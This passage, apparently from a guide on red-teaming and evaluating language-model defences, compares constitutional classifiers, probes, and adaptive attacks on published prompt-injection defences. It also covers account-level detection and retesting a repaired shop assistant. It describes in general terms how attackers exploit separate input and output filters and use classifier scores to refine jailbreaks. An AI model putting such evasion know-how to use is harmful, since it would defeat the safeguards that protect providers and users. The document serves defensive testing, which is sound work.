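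### Filters before and after the model

A provider can also put filters around the model instead of changing it. Sharma and colleagues wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden topics, and used a language model to generate training examples from it. They then trained one classifier to check the user's message and another to check the answer as the model writes it. The second classifier can stop an answer partway through.

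Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that these filters cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86 to 4.4 per cent. The filters also raised computing costs by 23.7 per cent and refusals of harmless questions by 0.38 percentage points, which would mean 3,800 more refusals a day on a service that receives a million harmless questions daily. Anthropic adds that participants in a bounty programme found one universal jailbreak.

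Later attacks exploited the separation between the two classifiers, since a question and an answer can each look harmless on its own. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with one classifier that reads the question and answer together. The single classifier was harder to get past but used 50 per cent more compute than the pair.

To reduce compute, they put a lighter classifier in front of the stronger one. It checked all traffic and passed on about 10 per cent. If the stronger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per conversation and the lighter one uses a third of that, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, with more than three-quarters of it used by the first check.

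The final system replaces the first check with a probe. The probe uses learned weights to take a weighted sum of numbers the main model has already calculated, so it adds almost no computation. It sends 5.5 per cent of traffic to the external classifier, which reduces average computation to about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth of the previous level. The system combines the probe's score with the classifier's for those conversations.

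| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Refusals in production | Filter cost compared with first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier for both sides | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The refusal rate in the first row is below 0.38 per cent because that row describes a newer version of the 2025 design. Anthropic says the final system adds about 1 per cent to the computing needed to run the model.

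The savings are clearer than the gain in security. Vulnerabilities fell from 0.019 to 0.005 per 1,000 attempts, but the lower figure is based on one discovery. At the rate in the first row, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. The systems also protected different models, and the questions and payments changed between tests. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system, but bounty participants hadn't found one for the two-stage system either, and experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

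Testers should consider the quality of the answers as well as whether they get past the filter. Cunningham and colleagues applied two of the attacks to Claude Opus 4 on a set of difficult science questions, and its accuracy fell from 74.2 per cent to 49 per cent with one and 32.3 per cent with the other. An attacker who gets past a filter in this way may receive a confident but wrong answer, so a successful attack that leaves the model's abilities intact is a more serious finding.

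### When the attacker adapts to the defence

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences with attacks designed for each one. The original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero for most of the defences.

| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Added or repeated instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% |
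| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel, MELON | 95% for MELON, every trial for Data Sentinel |

The rates show how little a fixed set of attacks can reveal, but they can't be used to rank the defences because the tests used different tasks. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1 per cent of AgentDojo's fixed attacks. MELON looked somewhat stronger when the attacker didn't know how it worked, with attacks succeeding 76 per cent of the time. A test that hides the defence from the tester can therefore overstate its strength.

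More than 500 people also attacked the defences in an online competition. Together they succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent. This shows that successful attacks can exist even when an automated search finds none. The comparison is between a crowd's combined efforts and one program, so a typical person may not be better than the search.

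These attackers had large computing budgets, and when they attacked filters, their search received the filter's confidence score after each attempt. A customer of the shop would see only a refusal. People who build defences can object that these advantages are unusual. Nasr and colleagues answer that a defence isn't truly secure if a day on a cluster of GPUs can break it. They are right about a defence's ultimate strength, but a client may reasonably accept a defence that makes an attack cost more than the attacker could gain.

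Defenders can also argue that filters should work in layers, so that one catches attacks another misses. Sharma and colleagues designed their system this way and did not claim that any single classifier was perfect. Nasr and colleagues found that combining filters didn't stop their attacks, though they accept that filters are useful against less skilled attackers.

Anthropic's classifiers weren't among the 12 defences, and the two sets of results use different measures. If an attacker makes 10,000 attempts at one goal and only the last works, the attacker has reached 100 per cent of their goals but found only 0.1 vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts. The same filter could therefore have an attack success rate above 90 per cent by one paper's measure and 0.005 vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts by the other's. A tester should report both the share of goals reached and how many attempts or hours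 each goal took.

### Watching the account instead of the message

An attacker who needs thousands of attempts leaves a record of them. A provider can look for accounts that send requests at unusually regular intervals, collect many refusals or share devices with other suspicious accounts, even if no single message looks harmful. It can then slow or suspend those accounts without changing the model.

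*Inference-Layer Security* (Lee, 2026) tested this idea on simulated data because providers don't publish labelled records of attacks. The simulation includes jailbreak attempts, stolen accounts, floods of requests and distillation, in which a competitor collects a model's answers to train its own. Lee trained a detector to classify each session, using measurements from that session and the account's previous seven days.

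Lee scored the detector by the area under its precision-recall curve, which shows how precision changes as the detector flags more sessions and catches more of the attackers. A perfect detector has an area of 1, while one that guesses at random has an area about equal to the share of malicious sessions.

| Labels used to score the detector | Sessions labelled malicious | Area |
|---|---|---|
| True labels from the simulation | 3.22% | 0.993 |
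| Labels confirmed by investigators | 0.70% | 0.609 |
| Operational labels | 1.47% | 0.313 |

The detector made the same predictions each time. Operational labels, the kind a provider would normally have, come from the platform's own policy decisions, such as suspending an account. They contain mistakes because the rules flag some innocent users and miss attackers who leave before any rule catches them. Many labels also arrive late. In the simulation, only 10 per cent of distillation sessions ever receive a label, and the median delay is about 90 days.

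Bad labels can make a good detector look poor. Suppose 300 of 10,000 sessions are malicious and the detector flags exactly those 300. The provider's records list 150 sessions as malicious, of which 120 really are and 30 are innocent. Scored against those records, the detector has a precision of 120/300, or 40 per cent, and a recall of 120/150, or 80 per cent, although both are actually 100 per cent.

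A provider that measures 0.313 can't conclude that its detector is excellent despite the low score, because a bad detector would also score badly. The provider needs better labels to tell whether the detector or the existing labels are at fault. A penetration test can supply some, since the tester knows which test accounts carried out attacks. The provider can also investigate a random sample of ordinary accounts, including ones the detector didn't flag.

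Lee calls the result against true labels an optimistic ceiling. Each attacking account in the simulation uses only one type of attack, which makes it easier to recognise. Even under these conditions, a threshold that catches 99.3 per cent of malicious sessions would also flag 1 per cent of innocent ones, and nearly a quarter of the flagged sessions would be innocent. That is about 9,700 innocent sessions flagged per million. Slowing flagged accounts down or asking for further checks would do less harm than suspending them.

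The detector was also much better at detecting attacks than at identifying their type. When it assigned each session to the most likely category, it almost never picked distillation or jailbreak, because about 97 per cent of sessions were benign. A provider that wants to send each type of attack to a different team would need a separate threshold for each type.

### Retesting a changed model

A retest of a model should measure whether the change helps against inputs the developer hasn't seen, and what drawbacks it has for ordinary users. The tester repeats the original input only as a first check, then uses the inputs held back from the report and newly written ones. The oracle and sampling settings should be the same as before.

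The tester also needs time to attack the new defence. If the shop has added a filter, the tester should know how it works and be free to revise the attack after each result. Both versions should be tested with the same number of attempts, the same hours of work and attackers of similar skill. Otherwise, a tester who had less time for the second round could report a large improvement in a model that hadn't changed. For example, if each attempt independently has a 4 per cent chance of success, an attacker reaches 87 per cent of the goals with 50 attempts per goal, but only 34 per cent with ten.

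Some harmless questions should resemble the attack. A customer whose opened kettle is faulty may have a right to return it, and a repaired assistant that refuses to discuss opened kettles couldn't help that customer. The tester should also repeat tasks unrelated to returns, such as explaining delivery charges, because changing a model's weights can affect other abilities.

Suppose the shop tries two repairs for the false return period. One blocks the reported message, and the other retrains the model on several hundred similar messages. For the adaptive test, the tester chooses 40 false statements about the shop's policies and tries up to 50 times to get the assistant to confirm each one.

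| Test | Before | Message blocked | Model retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported message, 20 attempts | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| New messages, 400 with one attempt each | 96 (24%) | 92 (23%) | 16 (4%) |
| Adaptive attack, 40 goals | 34 (85%) | 33 (83%) | 26 (65%) |
| Harmless questions refused, out of 1,000 | 2 | 2 | 14 |
| Other tasks done correctly, out of 1,000 | 942 | 941 | 933 |

By blocking the message, the shop removed one input but left the weakness almost as it was. The success rate of new messages fell by only one percentage point, and with 400 messages in each round, a difference of up to about six points could easily be chance. The first row alone doesn't show this, because both repairs appear to have worked there.

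Retraining helped much more. A customer who tries one new message now succeeds 4 per cent of the time instead of 24. However, a persistent attacker still reaches 26 of the 40 goals, and the assistant refuses 12 more harmless questions in every 1,000. The small drop on other tasks could be chance, so the tester should repeat those tests with more questions before attributing the drop to retraining.

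The shop might accept the retrained model if a false confirmation does little harm and staff check refunds anyway. If the assistant can issue refunds by itself, 26 successes in 40 is too many, and the shop should require a person to approve refunds while the developer keeps working on the model. The next retest will need a new set of messages because the developer has now seen these.
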